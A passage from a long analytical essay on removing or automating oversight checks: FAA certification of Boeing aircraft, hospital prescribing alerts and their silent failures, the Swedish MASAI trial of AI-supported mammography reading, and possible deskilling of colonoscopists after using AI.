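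The best-known staffing figures date from after the door-plug accident and cover oversight in general, so they don't measure how much time inspectors spent on certificates. Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA sent about two dozen inspectors to Renton and perhaps half a dozen to the supplier Spirit AeroSystems in Wichita for a six-week audit. The number assigned to Boeing and Spirit plants rose from 24 before the accident to about 53 a year later, according to The Air Current. Even so, Renton had 11 inspectors for 12,000 employees when senators questioned the number, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Facing skeptical Senate committee, FAA chief defends Boeing oversight*.

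Delays caused by FAA signing are also hard to separate from delays caused by bad production. AviationPros expected the extra scrutiny to slow deliveries of both models. But in January 2022, the month before the FAA took over the 787's certificates, Boeing had already put the cost of that model's delivery halt at $5.5 billion. Boeing delivered 600 airplanes in 2025, its most since 2018, according to Airways' *FAA* (2026). The FAA issued all MAX and 787 certificates for the first nine months of that year, so its involvement did not prevent a recovery, though deliveries might have been higher without it.

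Taking back certificate approvals from Boeing did not address defects in airplanes that already had certificates. In December 2021 the FAA separately ordered inspections of certain 787s in service because of requirements missed during assembly. Other delivered jets may have had the same defects as those in storage. Boeing and the FAA saw no immediate danger, and airlines could have any repairs done at scheduled maintenance.

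### Should inspectors look earlier?

One argument for delegation is that inspectors can do more good during assembly than by checking finished airplanes. The FAA argued that returning the certificates lets its staff watch critical assembly stages, examine trends and check that mechanics follow the approved design. The door-plug accident supports this argument, since the FAA's own final check did not stop that airplane from leaving the factory. Inspectors are also scarce. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that a third of the inspector posts in the office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. Those inspectors oversee an airline, so the vacancies are only weak evidence of how hard it would be to find more inspectors for Boeing.

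The argument works only if the FAA uses the time well, and DOT OIG found serious problems with the agency's past oversight of production. Over three years the FAA did more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when its rules required 54. But inspectors chose what to audit largely based on their own experience and what was happening that day. They rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays. Final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no complete list of those it had audited. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 plant, inspectors classed only three as systemic, the category for which Boeing must look for a root cause.

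Better checks early in production could have caught manufacturing errors in the 787's fuselage. Manufacturers are supposed to inspect the first example of a part in full, to prove that their process can make it correctly. Boeing and its suppliers had a complete first inspection for only one of seven fuselage sections, and that was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first did the inspection on its 534th section. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the gaps in the inspection records. Seven sections are too few to prove that the missing inspections caused the errors, but the pattern is a good reason to investigate whether they did.

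Critics of delegation worry most about independence. FAA managers told the auditors that Boeing's unit is most likely to feel pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the only thing the airplane still needs before delivery. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. The managers who wanted to return the certificates to Boeing in 2023 did not know about the ongoing investigations.

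In her letter, Cantwell pressed the FAA to explain what Boeing would have to achieve before the agency returned the certificates. The FAA had accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set specific, measurable criteria, with a target date of September 30, 2025. The alternating weeks began the day before that target date. Neither of the FAA's announcements about returning the certificates lists any such criteria. The FAA had also given itself until September 2027 to assess whether its audit-tracking system met inspectors' needs, and it returned the certificates more than a year before that deadline.

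The critics' strongest objection is to the lack of published criteria and data. Their case for keeping FAA staff at the end of the production line is weaker, because the worst faults can be hidden by then. The FAA could partly address both concerns by continuing to issue a small, random share of certificates itself, without telling Boeing in advance which airplanes it would pick. This would keep its inspectors in practice and give it results to compare with Boeing's. In July 2026 the FAA promised to continue inspections, audits and monitoring, but did not commit to such a sample.

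## Hospital computer alerts: which warnings are ignored and which are switched off

Factories and Boeing relied on people to inspect products, but hospital prescribing systems use software to check doctors' orders. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with its rules and shows a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor then reviews the warning and either changes the order or dismisses it. This review lapses when doctors stop reading the warnings. Hospitals also switch some warnings off, and others stop appearing by accident.

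*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the drug interaction alerts at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The software checks whether a new drug forms a dangerous combination with anything else ordered for the patient in the seven days before or after. A group of the hospital's doctors and pharmacists has sorted the combinations by risk. If a combination is very severe, the software interrupts the order, and a doctor who wants to go ahead must type a reason and confirm it with a password. Severe combinations produce a pop-up that needs no answer, and the rest appear only in an information bar.

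Other alerts remind clinicians of something they have not done, such as ordering a yearly thyroid test for a patient on a drug that can damage the thyroid.

### How often doctors override warnings, and how often they should

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ran from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for an average to mean much. The reasons doctors enter don't show which overrides were inappropriate either, since a careful doctor and a tired one might both type "Will monitor", which was among the most common.

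A better way to judge overrides is to look at the patients' records. Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, had two doctors do this for 274 patients at two Swedish health centers, for whom the software had shown 405 warnings. The doctors judged that 35 of the warnings, about 9%, justified action before the patient's next regular visit. These were four of the nine warnings in the most serious category, 31 of the 197 in the middle one and none of the 199 in the lowest.

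In many of the other cases, someone had already dealt with the problem. All 20 middle-category warnings involving the blood thinner warfarin were for patients already having regular clotting tests. Tukukino and colleagues point out that earlier warnings may have prompted some of these precautions, so a warning that looks useless today may have been useful the first time. The judgments are also somewhat uncertain. The two assessors initially agreed on 86% of the warnings, but they could have agreed on many of these by chance, because both thought that most warnings needed no action.

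A high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue, because a good doctor will override most warnings if few deserve action. Suppose 90 of 1,000 warnings deserve action. A doctor who judges every warning correctly acts on those 90 and overrides the other 910. A doctor who reads none of them and acts on 90 at random will catch about eight of the warnings that deserve action and miss 82. Both doctors have an override rate of 91%. Researchers also lack clear criteria for alert fatigue, as Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note.

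The rate also varies with how the software presents the warning. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1%. Doctors may have heeded the mandatory alerts because they flagged more serious problems, or because the software made them hard to ignore.

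Some warnings are worth having even if doctors nearly always dismiss them. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

### A second look at overrides in Leuven

At Leuven, pharmacists read the reasons doctors give for overriding the most severe warnings, and contact the doctor if a drug combination still looks dangerous. Over two years, the software issued 38,409 of these warnings and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations.

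The results for different drug combinations show how little an override rate reveals about a warning's value:

| Combination | Warnings doctors overrode | Overrides pharmacists reviewed | Share leading to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (a blood thinner) and another blood thinner | 92.4% | 7,216 | 1.1% |
| Statin and certain antibiotics (macrolides) | 86.6% | 477 | 12.6% |
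| Valproic acid (an epilepsy drug) and a carbapenem antibiotic | 88.9% | 63 | 15.9% |
| Drug that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, and a drug that boosts the enzyme | 92.4% | 107 | 17.8% |

Doctors overrode the first and last warnings equally often, but pharmacists were 16 times as likely to object to an override of the last one. Even so, the blood-thinner warning led to more recommendations, 80 compared with 19, because it appeared so often, and doctors accepted all 80. A committee that switched off this warning because of its 92.4% override rate would have removed the pharmacists' prompt to review those cases.

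Doctors often replace one blood thinner with another, and the software warns them if the two orders fall within its seven-day window, even if the patient never takes both drugs together. Narrowing the window would remove many false alarms and keep the real ones. Leuven later customized its windows, a change that *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) was meant to evaluate. Doctors disagreed about the old warning, and in a survey, 56 called warnings about combined blood thinners the least useful kind while 53 called them the most useful.

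Van De Sijpe and colleagues take the low share of recommendations as evidence that most overrides were justified. They are probably right, since so many of the warnings concerned drugs the patient was not taking together. But pharmacists who find nothing wrong in 31 cases out of 32 may start to miss problems, as the mammogram readers did when cancer was rare. The study did not measure what share of problems the pharmacists caught, but the hospital could do so with seeded errors.

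Having pharmacists review overridden warnings takes fairly little staff time. The service used half of one full-time post, which also covered other checks. Pharmacists read about 40 overrides for each recommendation that a doctor accepted. They did not review every override, partly because the system hid repeat warnings about the same patient for 14 days after a pharmacist had reviewed one.

### Clickbusters: retiring alerts on purpose

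Clinicians can routinely click past an alert without anyone having decided that it is useless. The alert still takes up their time, and the hospital can still count it as a safeguard, but it can also help the occasional clinician who reads it. If a committee retires the alert, staff no longer have to dismiss it and someone is responsible for the decision, but clinicians who would have read the warning lose it.

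In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to replace the first situation with the second. Its records system had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of them, or 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe the resulting program, called Clickbusters. Volunteers each picked one or more alerts and took them through ten steps:

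1. Read the alert's logic, including when it fires and what it asks for.
2. Look up how often it fires and how often staff accept it.
3. Find out who built it, why, and what has changed since.
4. See it as users do, by reading sample cases and comments and writing to people who often receive it.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
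7. Discuss the options with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the system, keeping the old version in case it is needed again.
9. Test the new version and release it.
10. Measure the results and share them.

The 24 volunteers included doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and most had training in customizing the records system. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the program's sponsors decided on each of their proposals or sent it to a clinical committee. Volunteers competed for points and a "golden mouse" trophy. Evaluating a change earned more points than any other stage, but there was also a prize for removing the most clicks, which could tempt someone to cut a useful alert.

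The volunteers seem to have cut selectively. Of the 84 alerts they reviewed, the hospital switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Alerts then fired about 71,000 fewer times a week, or about 15% less. A single retired alert, about chronic care management, accounted for 40,813 of that drop, or 57%. Only 42,982 weekly firings had interrupted anyone before the review, so many of the 71,000 must have been alerts that staff could ignore without clicking, although the hospital's news report called them all "interruptive."

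The count may be slightly too high. The program began in March 2020, when the pandemic was changing hospital work, so McCoy and colleagues adjusted for the trend in alerts that nobody had modified. If those alerts fired 20% less often, the researchers credited the program with 80% of the drop in the modified ones. This is correct for an alert that the hospital switched off. But suppose the volunteers made a change that had no effect, and the alert went from 100 firings a week to 80 because of the pandemic. The method would attribute a drop of 16 firings a week to their change, when the right number is zero.

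The published results contain no patient outcomes, which is a more serious gap. Under step ten, volunteers should watch related measures of care quality, but McCoy and colleagues report only how often the alerts fired. If staff had accepted the chronic care alert at the hospital's average rate of 1.5%, they would have acted on it about 600 times a week. The true number was probably lower, since the reviewers thought the alert unnecessary. The hospital could have checked for harm by comparing how many patients received the recommended care before and after it switched the alert off.

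Few hospitals could say whether retiring an alert had hurt anyone. It is also hard to know whether the alert had been protecting patients, because only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

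Override counts are still a sensible way to choose which alerts to examine. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) started with the alerts that staff at a Jeddah hospital overrode most. They proposed switching off four and refining others, which they expected to remove about 32% of the hospital's most severe alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

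Mayo's experts then asked why staff overrode these alerts. Nurses overrode 98% of one set of warnings about suicidal thoughts. The experts blamed the design, because a diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could trigger the alert, whatever the reason for admission. Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, surged in April 2023, just after the clinic ended universal masking, although nobody had changed the alert's logic. It was interrupting bedside nurses who considered isolation a job for infection-control staff. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to those staff instead.

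Committees cannot switch off every alert that staff ignore. About half of the interruptions at Mayo came from alerts with regulatory or compliance purposes, such as reminders to plan a patient's discharge. A hospital may feel obliged to keep these, in which case staff will probably go on clicking past them.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

Users soon complain about an alert that fires too often. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, and many users reported the fault immediately. But users see nothing to report when an alert stops firing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found two alerts at the same hospital that had failed to fire for years.

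One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for existing patients, whose records still had the old code, but not for new ones. New patients were not due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the failure had no visible effect at first. After that, the number of alerts declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert did not work during a demonstration. By then it had failed to fire an estimated 9,774 times.

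The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found a second failure. A reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires had not appeared for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never be satisfied. The researchers estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to appear, though far fewer children were affected because the same alert can fire many times for one child.

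Such faults are probably common. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 27 had seen alerts malfunction, although people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that offered smokers help with quitting unless they were already taking a drug for it. When a nasal spray for dry eyes containing one of those drugs came on the market, the software counted it as treatment for smoking. One of the researchers noticed the error only after seeing a Facebook ad for the spray. In the same set of cases, users' comments, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", had exposed several false alarms.

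Hospitals can look for alerts that have stopped firing by tracking how often each one fires. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues did this for 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which staff or users had noticed. In one, a reminder to record cancer patients' height, which affects chemotherapy doses, had stopped because it was written for a department that the records system no longer used. They could not explain nine other odd patterns, partly because the system overwrote old versions of its rules.

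This monitoring produces false alarms of its own. Kassakian and colleagues also tried automatic statistical tests, which flagged 62 alerts, but at most four were confirmed malfunctions. An analyst reading such a list faces much the same problem as a doctor reading drug warnings. Mayo's newer method starts with the alerts that staff override most, so it is good at finding noisy ones, but an alert that went silent before the study period would have no overrides to count.

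A more direct test would be to run fictional patients through the system regularly and check that the right alerts appear. These patients are seeded errors for the software, much like the failed amiodarone demonstration. The hospital would need to re-enter them each time, because a test patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code, and the alert would have appeared to work.

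### Switching an alert back on

None of these studies describes a hospital that retired an alert on purpose, found that care had suffered and brought it back. The closest case is the flu-vaccine reminder in Oregon, which staff switched off after each flu season and were supposed to switch on again before the next. They missed the 2011–12 and 2014–15 seasons. Both times, the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave, and the hospital had no system to remind anyone else.

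Restoring an alert takes far less staff time than restoring a factory inspection. Brigham and Women's fixed the amiodarone alert the day after discovering the fault, and it began firing again for every patient still on the drug who was due a test. The lead alert started working again when someone removed the mistaken conditions without recording the change. But it covers only children aged 23 to 29 months, so many of those it had missed were by then too old to trigger it. The alerts for three- and four-year-olds had kept working and may have caught some of them. To find the rest, the hospital would have had to search its records for children who had never been tested.

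## Breast screening: a trial of replacing the second reader

In most European screening programs, a second radiologist reads every mammogram. Unlike Vanderbilt, which switched off alerts without reporting what happened to patients, Swedish researchers who wanted to drop the second radiologist ran a randomized trial first and followed the patients for two years.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

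A radiologist reading alone misses some cancers that a colleague would catch. Double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a pooled estimate cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The Swedish program finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so this is a modest gain for twice the work. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading, with a joint decision or a further opinion when the two readers disagree. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to do this comfortably.

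Even two readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some interval cancers had not yet formed or were too small to see at screening, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so people running a program that drops a reader need to know whether interval cancers increase.

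### How the trial worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. 7.2% scored 10, so about 92% of the examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

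Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They made the final decision. They were told to call back women the software placed in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of that group.

The researchers showed readers the scores on purpose. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. People miss more targets when they expect few, as the baggage and mammogram experiments found, and the trial tried to confine that weakness to images where there was little to miss. Lång and colleagues give the numbers for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

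| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many more cancers a second reader finds. Suppose the second reader adds the same proportion of cancers at every score, in line with the pooled estimate of 0.44 out of about five. A second reading would then find one more cancer in about every 160 examinations that score 10, but only one in about every 10,000 that score 1 to 9.

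However, earlier studies of the same software found that about 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10. More than half of the cancers that screening misses may therefore be in the group that no longer has a second reader, although many of them would have been invisible to any reader.

The researchers also set a safety limit. They could stop the trial after 80,000 women if the AI group's screening found only three cancers per 1,000, but it found 6.1 per 1,000.

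### Results, and what "non-inferior" means

The final results come from Hernström and colleagues and from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
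| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (9% to 51% more), and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. Sensitivity is the trial's estimate of the detection rate, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result.

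A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set this margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in work into account. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the new method narrowly passed. An increase of 18%, the worst case within the interval, would mean one more interval cancer for about every 3,200 women.

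Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI in the trial, but this does not establish that AI reduces them. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless attributes the difference to AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper in favor of AI-supported reading, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

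The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The groups were almost the same size and should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, which is probably too many to be chance alone. Screening with AI presumably found some of the extra cancers early, before the next screening would have detected them. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would not benefit them. The trial found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring.

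The next screening round should help settle this. If AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round.

### One review of two

MASAI is a clear example of withdrawing a review on the basis of evidence. The researchers decided beforehand what they would measure, how much worse a result they would tolerate and when they might stop. The FAA could not produce such criteria when its officials first asked to return certificates to Boeing.

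The researchers also removed less human review than "replacing a reader with AI" suggests. A radiologist still read every image, and two still read the riskiest ones. The trial is therefore no evidence for letting software clear mammograms alone. Nor does it support dropping the second reader without adding AI, because it measured only the combined effect of having fewer second readings, which could cause cancers to be missed, and adding the AI's scores and marks, which could help find them.

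The trial also compared against a fairly weak form of double reading, because in this part of Sweden the second radiologist can see what the first decided. In Copenhagen, the two readers don't see each other's decisions, so the second may be more likely to catch what the first missed. A program like Copenhagen's could lose more by giving up its second reader.

### Years of use, new software and new readers

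The trial enrolled women for 20 months, which is too short to show how radiologists will read after ten years with the software. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance. They inferred that there was no harmful automation bias because false alarms did not increase, but that only addresses readers who trust a high score too much. A reader who trusts a low score too much misses cancers, and radiologists found only about one cancer per 5,000 images with scores of 1 to 7. The overall interval cancer rate suggests that trusting low scores too much did not do great damage during the trial. The team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read low-risk images with and without a score.

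The software has also changed since the trial, which used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The new version would therefore send more of the cancers found at screening to two readers, but about as many of the cancers that radiologists had missed would still go to one.

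Software's scores can also change when it moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system live at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because its scores had shifted. Such a shift matters more when the score decides who gets a second reader, because the screening program could unintentionally drop some reviews.

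Almost all of the trial's 16 radiologists had learned to read without this software, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Their successors may never build up the same unaided skill, and they may also get less practice. A radiologist who did 5,000 readings a year would do about 2,800 if the same staff shared the smaller workload, while the European expert group suggests at least 3,500. A program could keep its radiologists above that number by employing fewer, but then it would have less capacity to go back to using a second reader.

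### Programs that have dropped a reader

Copenhagen's program introduced AI software without waiting for a randomized trial. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that since November 18, 2021, the software and one radiologist have read low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists have read the rest. The decision to use the software relied on a simulation with 114,421 past examinations. Procurement and installation took three months. The program began with a cautious threshold and raised it in May 2022.

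*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women screened before and after the change. Vejborg summarizes the results as a 33.5% cut in readings and a rise in cancers found from 0.70% to 0.82% of women. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because the two groups of women may have differed. In February 2026, more than four years after the change, Vejborg still listed interval cancers among the next steps.

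The Copenhagen figures also show that the remaining radiologist finds cancers the software misses. By the end of 2022, radiologists had found 14 cancers in 53,438 examinations that the software rated low-risk. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, and only the radiologists had earlier images for comparison. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this took about 76 hours of reading for each cancer found, so a manager short of radiologists will be tempted to drop that reading as well.

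In June 2023, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of its two mammogram readers with AI, after a study that compared several ways of reading the mammograms of 55,581 women. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. The hospital is now looking at using AI alone.

Public screening in New South Wales, Australia, is starting with a narrower group, women having their first screening. Software will replace one of their two initial readers, after a staged rollout with 20% fewer callbacks, according to *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026).

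Sjödin (2025) listed Skåne, Värmland and Halland among the Swedish regions due to introduce AI-supported mammography, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many regions have begun. "AI-supported" does not always mean one reader, so neither source shows how many regions have dropped the second reader.

### Monitoring, and going back to two readers

A Danish national database tracks callbacks, cancers found and interval cancers in each screening round. Figures for callbacks and cancers found are available soonest, but they are hard to interpret. Copenhagen's callback rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46% with AI. This was one of the benefits the program hoped for, but a fall can also mean that readers are missing cancers. Researchers in MASAI watched for a drop in callbacks for that reason.

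Interval cancers are a better measure, but a program has to wait two years to count them. A program that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 88 at the rate MASAI found with double reading. A 20% increase, the size MASAI was designed to rule out, would add about 18, roughly as much as the number could vary by chance. Small programs would need to pool their data to notice such an increase.

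Seeded errors would be faster. The MASAI team is reviewing its interval cancers to find those that were visible in retrospect. A program could slip such images, with low scores attached, into the single-reading list and count how many the radiologists catch, much as Evans and colleagues did with known cancers. The team is also storing the trial's mammograms to test new software on cases with known outcomes, which would check the software but not how radiologists respond to it.

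MASAI's rule was to use standard double reading when the software failed to analyze an image, which happened for 342 women. This was easy because the same radiologists were already double-reading half of all the examinations. It would be harder for a program that had fully converted, because going back would mean 79% more readings for the same number of women, by the trial's figures. During a short outage, the images could wait. After a longer failure, the program would need more radiologists, and Sjödin notes that they take many years to train.

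Neither Vejborg nor Nicholls describes a plan for that situation or a result that would bring back the second reader. Lång and colleagues recommend monitoring the software but also do not propose a rule for switching back. The shortage of radiologists is the main argument for the change, but it would also make the change hard to undo. If a program finds a problem, it can have a second radiologist reread the stored images, and most of the women will be screened again within about two years, but either could come too late for an aggressive cancer.

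### Should programs wait for a second trial?

The European expert group suggests not using single reading with AI but supports adding AI to double reading. It rates its certainty in both recommendations as very low. The European Commission dates the group's decision on AI to July 2023, long before MASAI's final results, but the advice was still in place in July 2026. The advice also doesn't exactly match MASAI's design, which kept two readers for the riskiest images. Italian medical societies allow AI to sort mammograms for single or double reading but advise against replacing the second radiologist in general, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

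Others want the result repeated. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial could change screening "if its effectiveness is confirmed," and noted that it covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced readers. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) write in *ESR Essentials* that long-term outcome data are lacking, and they regard AI as an optional aid. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025) notes that Norway's screening intervals and callback rates differ from Sweden's, and that a similar Norwegian study is under way.

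The case for replication is strong, because the result on interval cancers was close to the margin and all the reading took place at one unit. But if the extra cancers were mostly dangerous ones, women in programs without AI are getting later diagnoses while they wait. Some programs can also barely staff double reading now. Programs could replicate the trial with less delay by drawing lots to decide which clinics convert first. Regions that introduce the software in stages have to choose an order anyway, and a random order would give them a second trial at little extra cost.

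## Colonoscopy, accounting and flying: whether unused skill is lost and comes back

A screening program that goes back to two readers needs radiologists who can still read images well without software. Any organization that wants to restore a check also depends on its staff's unaided skill, but few measure it. Researchers have studied that skill in doctors who look for growths in the bowel, accountants who track the value of a company's buildings and machines, and airline pilots. The studies of doctors and pilots include measurements. The study of accountants relies on interviews, but it is the only one that follows people as they relearn a task.

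### A fall in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a randomized trial. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, so that doctors had time to get used to it.

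Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

A doctor would hardly have noticed the change. On average, each did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so a fall of six percentage points meant finding adenomas in about two fewer patients over three months.

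Doctors call this measure the adenoma detection rate. Like the factory inspector's count of catches, it falls if doctors miss more adenomas or if fewer patients have any. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors catch, because nobody knows how many the patients had.

Budzyń and colleagues therefore adjusted for differences in the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their starting value (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). From the starting rate of 28.4%, that would be a fall to about 21.5%, slightly larger than the unadjusted fall.

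However, the researchers could adjust only for what the centers had recorded. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important.

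The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had looked as carefully as before, the rate on AI days should have been well above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain the fall on days with and without AI at least as well as a loss of skill would. Chance may also have played a part, since the difference between AI days and the earlier period was not statistically significant.

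Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to argue that trials comparing only results with and without AI exaggerate its benefits if using AI makes doctors worse without it. In such a trial, the software would appear to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both figures are below the 28.4% measured before the software arrived. The Swedish mammography trial may have the same problem, because the same radiologists read for both groups. Without measurements from before the software arrived, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from better results with it and how much from worse results without it.

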